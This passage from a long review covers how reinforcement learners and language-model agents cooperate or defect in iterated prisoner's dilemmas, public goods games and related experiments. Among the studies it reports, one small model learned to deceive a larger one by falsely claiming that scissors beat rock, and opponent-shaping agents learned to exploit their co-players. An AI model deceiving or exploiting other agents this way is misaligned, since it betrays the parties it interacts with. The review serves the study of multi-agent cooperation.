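| CD | C | 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 | 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4 |
| DC | D | 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4 |
| DD | D | 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4 |

Defecting still earns 1 extra point in the current round. But it moves the learner from the upper two rows to the lower two, which are worth 2 points less, or 1.6 after discounting. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.6 more in every row. Defecting becomes the better choice when γ falls below 1/2, the same threshold as for δ with grim trigger and tit-for-tat.

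This learner learns to cooperate unconditionally, in all four states, because playing against tit-for-tat never gives it a reason to learn anything else. If it trained only against a partner who always defects, cooperating would be worth 4 and defecting 5, so it would learn to defect unconditionally. Remembering one round is enough for it to store a reciprocal rule, but to learn one it needs experience with both partners who reward cooperation and partners who exploit it.

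Sandholm and Crites found that all their Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. All the learners had difficulty against another Q-learner, where their design made a difference. Sandholm and Crites varied three features of that design.

- **Length of history.** Learners that received a longer window of past rounds fared best, despite having many more states to learn about.
- **Type of memory.** Some learners stored a separate estimate for every history in a lookup table. Others used recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from round to round and can in theory retain something from arbitrarily far back. The lookup tables did better.
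- **Exploration.** Learners that went on experimenting for longer did better than those that settled early.

The second comparison suggests that a learner with the capacity to remember more will not necessarily use it well. A recurrent network can in principle remember more than a table covering a few rounds, but it has to learn what to remember while also learning how to play against an opponent that keeps changing. The networks were small ones from the mid-1990s, so the result may not apply to modern networks.

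Overall, the study found that more history improved results between learners. Later authors often cite it for the claim that simple learners end up always defecting, which is accurate for the memoryless pairs. The best amount of history may also depend on the opponent. *Mixed Memory Q-Learner*, a bachelor's thesis by Dollbo (2021), reports that different memory lengths suited different opponents. Her algorithm switched between lengths during play and did better against certain opponents, but it did not learn to cooperate with cooperative ones.

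### Why two learners pull each other towards defection

Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the correct values if, among other conditions, the environment follows fixed rules. An opponent playing tit-for-tat meets this condition, but another learner does not, because its behaviour changes with its own experience. When two Q-learners play each other, each still treats the other as part of a fixed environment.

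To see what this does, suppose your partner cooperates with probability p after you cooperate and with probability q after you defect. If you cooperate, you give up 1 point now. In return, your partner is more likely to cooperate in the next round by p − q, and her cooperation is worth 2 points to you. If your own moves don't depend on hers, cooperating pays only when

2δ(p − q) > 1.

Tit-for-tat has p − q = 1, which is more than enough to give the other player a reason to cooperate if δ is 0.8. But when two learners start with random moves, p and q are nearly equal for each, so at first neither has a reason to cooperate. Both learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate.

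Starting with some reciprocity may not be enough. If you cooperate most of the time and your partner takes your behaviour as given, she earns more by lowering p. That shrinks p − q, the difference that made cooperating worthwhile for you. She learns that exploiting you benefits her long before she learns that you will stop cooperating.

Reciprocal play between learners can be stable. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) gives three examples of deterministic two-round strategies that remain in place when the players take turns learning the best two-round response to each other. Learners have trouble reaching stable reciprocal play, so researchers have tried giving them some partners who already reciprocate, and changing the learning rule to account for the partner's learning.

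### Learning among fixed reciprocators

The first approach produced the strategy mentioned in the previous section, which reportedly beats a wide range of others. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (*Nature Communications*, December 2025) trained 49 Q-learners alongside 49 "mentors" with fixed strategies. Seven mentors used each of seven strategies: tit-for-tat, a generous version that forgives 30% of defections, win-stay-lose-shift, grim trigger, and three rules that are more elaborate. One of those three, *gradual tit-for-tat*, responds to each new defection with as many defections as the opponent has committed so far, then cooperates twice.

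In each training step, a learner played 20 rounds against a randomly chosen learner or mentor. Its table had 20 rows, 16 for the possible histories of two rounds and 4 for the second round of a game, when only one round has passed. The training setup favoured cooperation in two ways. First, the team set mutual defection at only 0.1 points, against 2 for mutual cooperation, to encourage cooperative strategies. Second, the learner's reward was 0.8 times its points for the round, plus a fifth of its average score for the game if it had scored at least as much as its opponent.

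The team calls the resulting strategy *memory-two bilateral reciprocity* and summarises it in three rules.

1. If you cooperated in the first round and the other player defected, cooperate again in the second.
2. If both of you defected in each of the last two rounds, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, copy the other player's last move.

It is tit-for-tat with two chances to return to cooperation. A player who always defects can exploit the second rule in one round out of three, but with the usual test payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 this earns 7/3 points a round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

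In a tournament with the seven mentor strategies, the new strategy came a close second to gradual tit-for-tat. It displaced all its rivals, including gradual tit-for-tat, in a simulated population that also included eight of Press and Dyson's zero-determinant strategies and whose players imitated more successful ones. The average payoff there was 2.938 with the new strategy and 2.900 without it. The new strategy also took over when the team added the two-round all-or-none strategy and the benefit of cooperating was twice its cost.

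The margin of 0.038 is small because the population's average was already close to the maximum of 3. In a population of about 50 without generous tit-for-tat, adding the new strategy raised the average from 1.78 to 2.94. Adding generous tit-for-tat instead raised it to 2.44.

Much of this advantage comes from the experiment's random first moves. A quarter of games therefore begin with mutual defection and half with one player defecting. Two tit-for-tat players never recover from either start, and average 2.25 points over all possible openings. Two players with the new strategy lose one round of cooperation after a mixed opening and two after mutual defection, so they average 2.9375, exactly the level the population reached. If everyone opened with cooperation, as tit-for-tat normally does, both pairs would earn 3 points in a game without errors.

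The experiment therefore mainly rewards recovery from a bad start. If the three rules are complete, though, a single mistaken defection in the middle of a game starts the same alternation as between two tit-for-tat players, because neither peace-making rule applies. The new strategy still dominated when players made errors on 1% of moves, but at 5% it shared the population with generous tit-for-tat, which needs only one round of memory.

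Two rounds of memory made the strategy possible, but the learners did not always find it. It emerged in only some training runs when they rarely met mentors, who already reciprocated, and in more runs when they met them more often.

### Learning that the other player is learning

The second approach, LOLA, changes what a learner tries to improve. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). They worked with *policy gradients*, in which a learner's policy depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and each step shifts the parameters in the direction that most increases the learner's payoff.

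Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' parameters and V₁ and V₂ for their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that the other player is about to take to improve V₂. The size and direction of that step depend on θ₁, because what the other player learns depends on how the LOLA learner treats her. If each player had just one parameter, this would add approximately the following term to the ordinary gradient:

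η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here η is the other player's learning rate. The first derivative measures how much I gain if your policy changes. The second measures how a change in my policy alters what you learn to do. In the example with p and q, an ordinary learner accounts only for the 1 point she loses by cooperating. A LOLA learner also accounts for the fact that a larger p − q makes you learn to cooperate, which gains her 2 points a round. She therefore has a reason to reward your cooperation and punish your defection before you have begun to respond.

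In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA learners with simple tabular policies learn something close to tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues concluded that it was crucial for each learner to calculate its effect on the opponent's learning step. Researchers now use the term *opponent shaping* for methods meant to steer how another agent learns.

LOLA assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a consistent version, calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each learner assumes it can shape the other without adapting to being shaped. LOLA can also move players away from a stable outcome that ordinary learning would preserve. According to *LOQA* (2024), another successor, stable opponent shaping, mixes LOLA with a more cautious method that has strong convergence guarantees. *LOQA* belongs to a group of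 newer methods that influence the opponent's estimates of the value of its moves, which avoids calculating the opponent's learning step.

*Advantage alignment*, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, proposed, made the idea cheap enough for large models. An *advantage* is the amount by which a move turns out better or worse than the player's average prospects in that situation. An ordinary learner makes a move more likely in proportion to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage alignment replaces this with

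A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …],

where A₂(t) is the other player's advantage and β sets the weight of the added term. The bracket summarises how well the learner has been doing lately. If it is positive, the added term makes moves that benefit the other player more likely. If it is negative, the same moves become less likely. The update thus contains a form of reciprocity, and Duque and colleagues prove that earlier opponent-shaping methods implicitly do the same thing.

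### Training language models in social dilemmas

Language models might be better placed to avoid the trap than learners that begin with random moves, because they have read a great deal about cooperation and their developers have trained them to be helpful. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this advantage survives reinforcement learning. They had several open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each play against itself, with each player rewarded only for its own points.

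They used three games. The first was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. In the second, the players divided hats, books and balls that each valued differently. The third, *Trust-and-Split*, added conversation. Each player draws a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each and then propose how many coins to take. The players do best over many rounds by reporting their hands truthfully and giving all the coins to whoever values them more.

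Ordinary training led to greedy play for every model family in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, the models learned to report their hands honestly but then claim all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using advantage alignment. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated with itself and with an unconditional cooperator, and defected against a defector after losing the first round. In a separate comparison, players trained with the full method averaged 2.96 points a round. When the researchers removed only the advantage-alignment term, the average was 1.0, the payoff for constant mutual defection. Both groups had the same access to past rounds, so memory cannot explain the difference.

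The results were more mixed in the harder games. In Trust-and-Split, two players trained with advantage alignment earned 41.6 points each per round, compared with 27.5 for two ordinary learners and a maximum of about 50. They also exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. Two of the eight training runs with advantage alignment still ended in greedy play. When the team applied the method to Olmo 3, a model from another family, with the same settings as for Qwen, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text.

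A cooperative model that does not reciprocate is easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to earn as much as it could in Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. Sometimes it claimed the coins by saying that scissors beat rock, and the large model accepted this. More reasoning might have prevented such a simple deception. A new learner trained against a frozen player that had learned through advantage alignment found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

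Shaping an opponent can also lead to exploitation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models trained to shape their co-players exploited them in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and two other games, whatever the co-players' initial tendencies. Press and Dyson's extortioner also exploited an opponent who improved his strategy in small steps. LOLA's extra term rewards any influence on the opponent's learning that raises the LOLA player's own payoff. Two players who shape each other may arrive at reciprocity because neither can exploit the other for long, but a shaper facing an ordinary learner doesn't have that constraint.

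Advantage alignment also requires information that rivals may not want to share. During training, each player's update uses the other's advantages, which depend on the other's rewards. A developer who trains a model against copies of itself has this information, but two companies training competing agents would have to disclose it to each other or estimate it. Once trained, the model needs only its own view of the game.

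## How do language-model agents play, and do they respond to what the other side did?

Piche and colleagues trained their models on the games themselves. Most researchers instead test a language model as its developer released it, without training it further. If such a model plays differently in round ten than in round one, the difference comes from the text in its prompt or from chance variation in its output.

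### How a model plays a round

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses a set-up with four steps in each round, and most other studies use a similar one.

1. A program writes the payoff table out as sentences, one for each possible outcome. The moves have neutral labels, such as J and F.
2. The program adds the record, which lists both players' moves and points in each past round, and asks the model for its next move.
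3. The model replies with one of the labels. The other player gets its own prompt, so neither sees the other's choice in advance.
4. The program works out the points, adds the round to both records and sends the next prompts.

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) quizzed their models about the rules, past moves and running totals, because a model that misread the record might look forgiving or hostile by mistake. The models answered most types of question with at least 80% accuracy. Llama 2 did much worse on totals when it had to add up the whole record itself, until the researchers put the totals in the prompt.

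### After a defection

Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 (2023) that it would play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. It cooperated in every round with a program that always cooperated and with a copy of itself. When a program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected nine times. It still tended not to return to cooperation after a defection when the researchers reordered or relabelled the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, or added a cover story.

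The nine defections earned GPT-4 90 points, while going back to cooperation would have earned it 72. But GPT-4 played more like grim trigger than like a player who cared only about points. Such a player would also have defected against the unconditional cooperator in round ten, when nobody could retaliate. GPT-4 did exploit its partner when the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, defecting in all ten rounds. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again.

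Fontana and colleagues got more cooperative results from two of their three models. Each model played 100-round games against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and in each round it saw the previous ten. They repeated each pairing 100 times.

- **Llama 2 (2023)** hardly cooperated with partners who cooperated 40% of the time or less. Its cooperation rose steeply when the partner's rate was between 60% and 70%, and it tolerated occasional defections above that.
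- **GPT-3.5 (2023)** changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with mostly hostile partners, but did not reach full cooperation even with a perfect cooperator.
- **Llama 3 (2024)** cooperated nearly all the time with a perfect cooperator, and in fewer than 30% of rounds with everyone else.

Llama 3's seemingly ruthless results are similar to what grim trigger would produce. Against a partner who cooperates 90% of the time, a grim-trigger player cooperates for about ten rounds on average, until the partner first defects, and then defects in the remaining ninety. Fontana and colleagues also found that grim trigger matched Llama 3 most closely among the standard strategies they compared.

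Random partners don't react to what the model does, so defecting earns more against them however often they cooperate. Llama 2's tolerance therefore lowered its score. These games can show a model's habits but not whether it would do well with a partner who reciprocates.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments that paired language models with partners that do react, mostly ten standard programs such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. In the last, three language models played each other, a random player and a program that guesses its opponent's strategy. The table shows how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. As before, the first letter is the model's own last move.

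| Model | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | over 99% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |

All three models almost always continued an unbroken run of cooperation, but they differed in what they did after a defection. Claude 3 Haiku usually cooperated again after the other player had exploited it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely did. Tit-for-tat would always cooperate after a round in which it defected and the other player cooperated (the DC column), but all three models did so less than 100% of the time. Gemini's numbers are closer to those of grim trigger.

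### Why some models look forgiving and others do not

The four percentages are averages over many partners, so they do not describe a fixed rule. What looks like a model's character is partly a response to its opponents. After being exploited, GPT-4o mini cooperated 47% of the time in the tournament above, but only 16% of the time in one that had the same chance of the game ending but where most of its opponents were standard programs. When Payne and Alloui-Cros kept reintroducing a random player into such a population, this rate rose from 16% to 23% for GPT-4o mini and from 3% to 11% for Gemini.

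The prompt also affects how models play. Adding one sentence about mistakes changed GPT-4's behaviour. In Akata and colleagues' ten-round games, Llama 2 cooperated in every round, even with a program that always defected. In Fontana and colleagues' 100-round games, it switched to steady defection against the same kind of program within about five to ten rounds. Fontana and colleagues told the model to get as many points as possible in the long run and gave it the running totals. Either the instruction or the totals might explain why it played differently, but so might other differences between the studies.

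Llama 3 was less forgiving than Llama 2, and GPT-4 was less forgiving than GPT-3.5, though the two GPT results come from different experiments. But Claude 3 Haiku came out a year after GPT-4 and forgave readily, so a model's age alone predicts little about how forgiving it is. The studies also measure forgiveness differently. Payne and Alloui-Cros counted how often a model cooperated right after being exploited. Fontana and colleagues also considered whether a model kept defecting after the other player had gone back to cooperating.

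### When the game may soon end

Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models the chance that the game would end after each round, to see whether they would cooperate less when another round was unlikely. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the grim-trigger threshold for δ is again 1/2.

| Chance of ending | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
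| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini stopped cooperating on the side of the threshold where, in theory, it should. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative and never defected first in its 194 moves. In these tournaments, strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase, and the others got fewer. GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third of five phases, and the final population was 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of a version of tit-for-tat that defects on its first move.

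Like GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 did not adjust its play to the chance of another round. Akata and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, also found that it did not change its behaviour in a known last round. People, by contrast, often cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

Each model also had to explain every move, which gave Payne and Alloui-Cros 31,949 short explanations. They had two other language models label a tenth of them. Gemini mentioned how long the game might last in about 95% of its explanations, and the OpenAI models in about 76%. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the game would end, then chose to cooperate because this might build trust if the game continued.

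Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models' reasoning shapes their moves, and some of the figures are consistent with this. When each round had a 25% chance of being the last, Gemini cooperated in 63% of the sampled moves whose explanations mentioned the time horizon and in 82% of the others. But this is a correlation, and a model could write a plausible explanation for a move it would have made anyway. Experiments that remove the written reasoning, discussed later, are a better test. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so small differences between conditions may be due to chance.

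### Models that write a whole strategy

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both 2024) to write complete strategies in plain language instead of choosing one move at a time. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into a computer program, which people could inspect before it played. For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 strategies that were meant to be aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

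With the basic prompt, the neutral strategies played almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Most opened with cooperation and then followed something like tit-for-tat, so pairs of them earned nearly the full 3 points a round. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points against its cooperative ones, which got 1.55, but cooperators earned more than either with each other. Claude's aggressive strategies earned only 1.42 points against cooperators.

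The strategies were less robust to mistakes. When Willis and colleagues reversed 10% of moves at random, the average payoff for two cooperative strategies fell from 3.00 to 2.62 for GPT-4o and from 2.99 to 2.07 for Claude. Two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25 with the same error rate, so Claude's strategies recovered from mistakes even less well than tit-for-tat. Claude's average rose to 2.51 when it first planned for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapted the plan to the game.

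Willis and colleagues also simulated populations of 12 players in which successful types replaced others until one type remained. With four players of each type at the start and no errors, the aggressive type took over in 14% of runs with GPT-4o's strategies and 4% with Claude's, compared with 33% expected by chance. With eight aggressive players at the start, it took over in 66% and 36% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance. GPT-4o's aggressive type roughly matched chance in that case because its strategies did better against each other than cooperative strategies did against them. A population that starts out mostly aggressive may therefore stay that way, even if the same model's cooperative strategies usually do better in a mixed one.

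Language models that choose move by move can also do well in tournaments. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that they matched, and sometimes beat, the best of 240 established strategies. When an opponent changed strategy mid-game, the models responded within a few rounds. The study describes them as nice, provocable and generous. Fontana and colleagues found that none of their models was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once in any condition, though they tested only older models against random opponents.

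### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that they can free-ride more in public goods games, even though one might expect them to understand why cooperation pays in a repeated game.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found a likely cause in the reasoning of Qwen3-8B (2025), a small open model. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the model assigned a probability p to its opponent cooperating. Cooperating would then earn 3p on average, and defecting would earn 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. The second amount is larger for every value of p, so the model defected.

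This calculation is correct for a single round but fails in a repeated game, because p depends on what the model does. The memoryless Q-learner described earlier failed in much the same way. Qwen3-8B had access to the record and at one point used it to estimate p, but it still did not account for its own influence on the next round.

Jung and colleagues compared three reasoning models with two *instruction-tuned* models, which developers train mainly to follow requests helpfully. Each model played 30-round games against fixed programs of the kind Press and Dyson described. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous and helped sustain cooperation. The table shows how much more often each model cooperated with generous opponents than with extortionate ones.

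| Model | Type | Difference in cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | Reasoning | +0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (2025) | Reasoning | +0.33 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (2025) | Reasoning | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B (2024 and 2025) | Instruction-tuned | −0.03 on average |

Two of the reasoning models clearly distinguished between the opponents, while the instruction-tuned models did not. Llama 3.1 cooperated more often just after the other player had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Qwen3-8B's difference rose to +0.80 with a one-sentence reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total, mainly because the model kept cooperating with generous opponents. The same reminder did not help Llama 3.1.

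Jung and colleagues treat a large difference as a sign of healthy reciprocity, but it does not necessarily mean a higher score. The extortioners here had a fixed strategy, and a player earns most against such opponents by always cooperating. The reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection with the extortioners.

In single-round games with no information about the opponent's reputation, however, the reasoning models cooperated more than the instruction-tuned models, 60% of the time compared with 20%. All five models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

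The same study tested whether play changed from one match to the next. Groups of five agents played repeated series of ten-round matches, and each agent saw anonymous totals of past moves from earlier matches. People in such series typically cooperate early in a match and defect near its end, and their first defection comes earlier as they gain experience. The language models showed no such pattern, and some defected early or switched back and forth. When Jung and colleagues instructed two of the five agents to keep cooperating, the other three cooperated more if they were reasoning models, but not consistently if they were instruction-tuned models.

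### Responding to partners without weighing the stakes

Huynh and colleagues tested whether newer models cooperate because it benefits them, using a game in which cooperating sometimes cannot benefit them. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps their remaining units. If it doesn't, everyone loses them with a known probability p.

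If all six pay 2 units every round, the pool reaches its target and each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. So the group should pay when p is above 1/2 and keep its money when p is below 1/2. When p is zero, there is no danger and any contribution is lost.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models of the kind a company might use to run many agents at once. Six copies of the same model played together. The table gives the average number of units each player contributed when p was zero, first with the ordinary prompt and then with neutral wording and a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

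| Model | Ordinary prompt | Own payoff stated as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (2026) | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 (2026) | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With the ordinary prompt, four of the five models contributed to preventing a disaster even when its risk was zero. Neutral wording alone made little difference to most of them. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing at zero risk, but contributed its usual share of about 20 at every risk above zero. When given the explicit goal, it also contributed less at a risk of 10% than at 90%. No other model adjusted as clearly.

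Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk, even though they mostly identified the more profitable plan at each level of risk when asked separately. Lack of understanding therefore does not fully explain their behaviour. Akata and colleagues had found a similar gap between understanding and action in a game where two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. GPT-4 correctly predicted from round five onward that its partner would alternate, but kept choosing its own favourite. It began to take turns only when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing.

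The newer models responded to their partners. Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five programs that always contributed the same amount. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in the model's contributions, while the risk level and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. For a player who always made the most profitable choice, risk would have explained half of the variation.

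However, their responses were often wasteful. If the other five never pay, the pool cannot reach 120, so an agent does best by paying nothing. Every model paid something at first, which could be a reasonable way to find out what the others would do. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost entirely stopped paying once the target could no longer be reached. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each paid over 11 more units after that.

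Habits that were harmless in one group caused failures in another. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game by contributing almost exactly 2 units each per round. Qwen3-235B usually did the same for nine rounds and then contributed nothing in the last, whether or not the pool still needed its contribution. When one copy of Qwen3-235B joined five copies of Gemini, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

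## Does a longer record make language-model agents cooperate more or less?

To measure how the length of the record affects cooperation, Liu and colleagues varied it and kept everything else the same. As far as they know, theirs was the largest such study to date. The models cooperated much more with a record of two rounds than with none, but on average they cooperated less as the record grew from two rounds to 80.

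### Seven models and nine record lengths

Liu and colleagues tested seven open models released between 2023 and 2025, ranging in size from Mistral 7B to GPT-OSS-120B. Two or three copies of the same model played each other, and all of them saw the same number of past rounds: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80. In the prompt, the researchers told each model that another round would follow with 99% probability, that its move might influence the other players later, and that it should maximise its long-run total. The model reasoned in up to 500 words before it chose. The team ran every combination of model, game and record length three times.

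The table below averages their results over the seven models. The numbers are cooperation rates in percent.

| Game | No record | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 43 | 100 | 98 | 88 | 87 |
| Public goods game | 14 | 73 | 78 | 63 | 51 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 31 | 63 | 74 | 59 | 39 |
| Trust game | 4 | 51 | 58 | 40 | 23 |

Across all 28 combinations of model and game, the average cooperation rate rose from 23% with no record to 77% with a record of two rounds, then fell to 50% with 80 rounds. In 23 of the 28 combinations, the models still cooperated more with an 80-round record than with none.

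Theory predicts the low cooperation rates in the "no record" column. In single-round games, all six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested also defected throughout. The older models that Liu and colleagues used were less consistent, cooperating 43% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Where cooperation declined

Liu and colleagues call the decline with longer records the "memory curse" and count it in 18 of the 28 combinations. Only two of those are in the prisoner's dilemma. The public goods game and the traveler's dilemma account for five each, and the trust game for six. These are some contrasting cases, again in percent:

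| Game | Model | No record | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Five of the seven models | 3 to 54 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Public goods game | Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust game | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Trust game | GPT-OSS-120B | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
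| Trust game | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5.3 | 100 | 98.0 | 90.2 | 98.3 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Llama 4 Scout | 35.2 | 0.4 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 100 |

The five models in the top row (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) cooperated in essentially every round of the prisoner's dilemma as soon as they could see one past round. The cooperation rate of the seventh model, Mistral 7B, fell from 96.9% at a record length of 2 to 85.3% at 80. So the fall in the average for this game comes mostly from GPT-OSS-20B.

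We can't tell from these perfect scores whether the five models would forgive a defection, because they almost never defected when playing their own copies. An 80-round record contained 80 rounds of mutual cooperation. GPT-4 also cooperated fully with its own copy, but it never forgave the program that defected once.

With a record length of 1, the five models cooperated from the first round, whereas without a record they defected in about half of their moves or more. The record is empty in the first round at both settings, but the prompt states how many past rounds the model can see, and this sentence alone may have changed their behaviour.

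Liu and colleagues classify the remaining ten combinations as immune, which they define as at least 95% cooperation at every history length. Their full results don't quite fit that definition. Only one of the ten reached 95% with no record, and Llama 4 Scout almost never cooperated in the traveler's dilemma with a record of one round. Counting only lengths of two or more leaves nine immune combinations, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation in the trust game dropped to 90.2% at a length of 10. It rose back to 98.3% with 80 rounds, so this combination doesn't belong among the declines either.

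In all 18 of those combinations, cooperation was lower with a record of 80 rounds than with a record of 2. It fell by more than 20 percentage points in 15 of them. The three smaller declines were all for Mistral 7B. In the trust game, for example, that model's cooperation rate fell from 37.8% to 34.8%, and it was only 21.8% with a record of one round.

In some cases, cooperation fell much more than earnings did. In the traveler's dilemma, only naming the highest price, $5, counts as cooperation. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate fell from 88.9% with a 2-round record to 8.0% with an 80-round record, but its average earnings fell only from $4.85 to $3.97 a round, about what each player earns if both name $4. Llama 4 Scout cooperated only 0.4% of the time with a 1-round record but still earned $4.00 a round. GPT-OSS-20B earned far less with an 80-round record, $2.17 a round, which is close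 to the equilibrium payoff of $2.

Each setting was also run only three times, and the results could vary widely between runs. With a 40-round record, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% cooperation in the traveler's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which is consistent with one run of nearly complete cooperation and two with almost none. The same model averaged 78% with a 5-round record and cooperated in every round of all three runs with a 10-round record. The averages over seven models are therefore more reliable than any single model's curve.

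### How long the games lasted

With a continuation probability of 0.99, fewer than 1% of games would reach the cap of 500 rounds. But Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as 500-round games and report about 378,000 reasoning traces, which is the number that 28 combinations × 9 lengths × 3 runs × 500 rounds would produce. So it's likely that every run lasted 500 rounds and the models were only told that the game could end at any time.

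This makes the decline look larger than it would be in games that really stopped at random. Fewer than half of those games would last the 80 rounds needed to fill an agent's record, whereas agents in a 500-round game play 420 rounds with a full record. Liu and colleagues also calculated earnings with each round weighted by the chance that a randomly stopped game would reach it. On the payoff scale used throughout, GPT-OSS-20B's results in the prisoner's dilemma were as follows:

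| Points per round | Record of 2 rounds | Record of 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 rounds equally | 1.89 | 1.14 |
| Weighted by the chance of being reached | 1.93 | 1.34 |

The weighted loss is about a fifth smaller but still large. With the long record, this model earned more in early rounds than in later ones.

### Agents that can move away from each other

Hishiki and colleagues found a steeper decline with much shorter records. They randomly placed 100 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a square whose opposite edges connect. Half started as cooperators and half as defectors. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with every agent within a certain radius, and each simulation lasted 500 steps.

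At every step, an agent's prompt listed its own position, strategy and score, along with each neighbour's distance, direction and current strategy. If the agent had a memory, the prompt also listed its last one, two or three interactions with each neighbour, including both players' choices and the payoff. The agent kept this record even if the neighbour moved out of range and came back later. The agent then chose one strategy, cooperate or defect, to use against all its neighbours, and decided where to move next. The program then reversed each agent's strategy with a probability of 3%.

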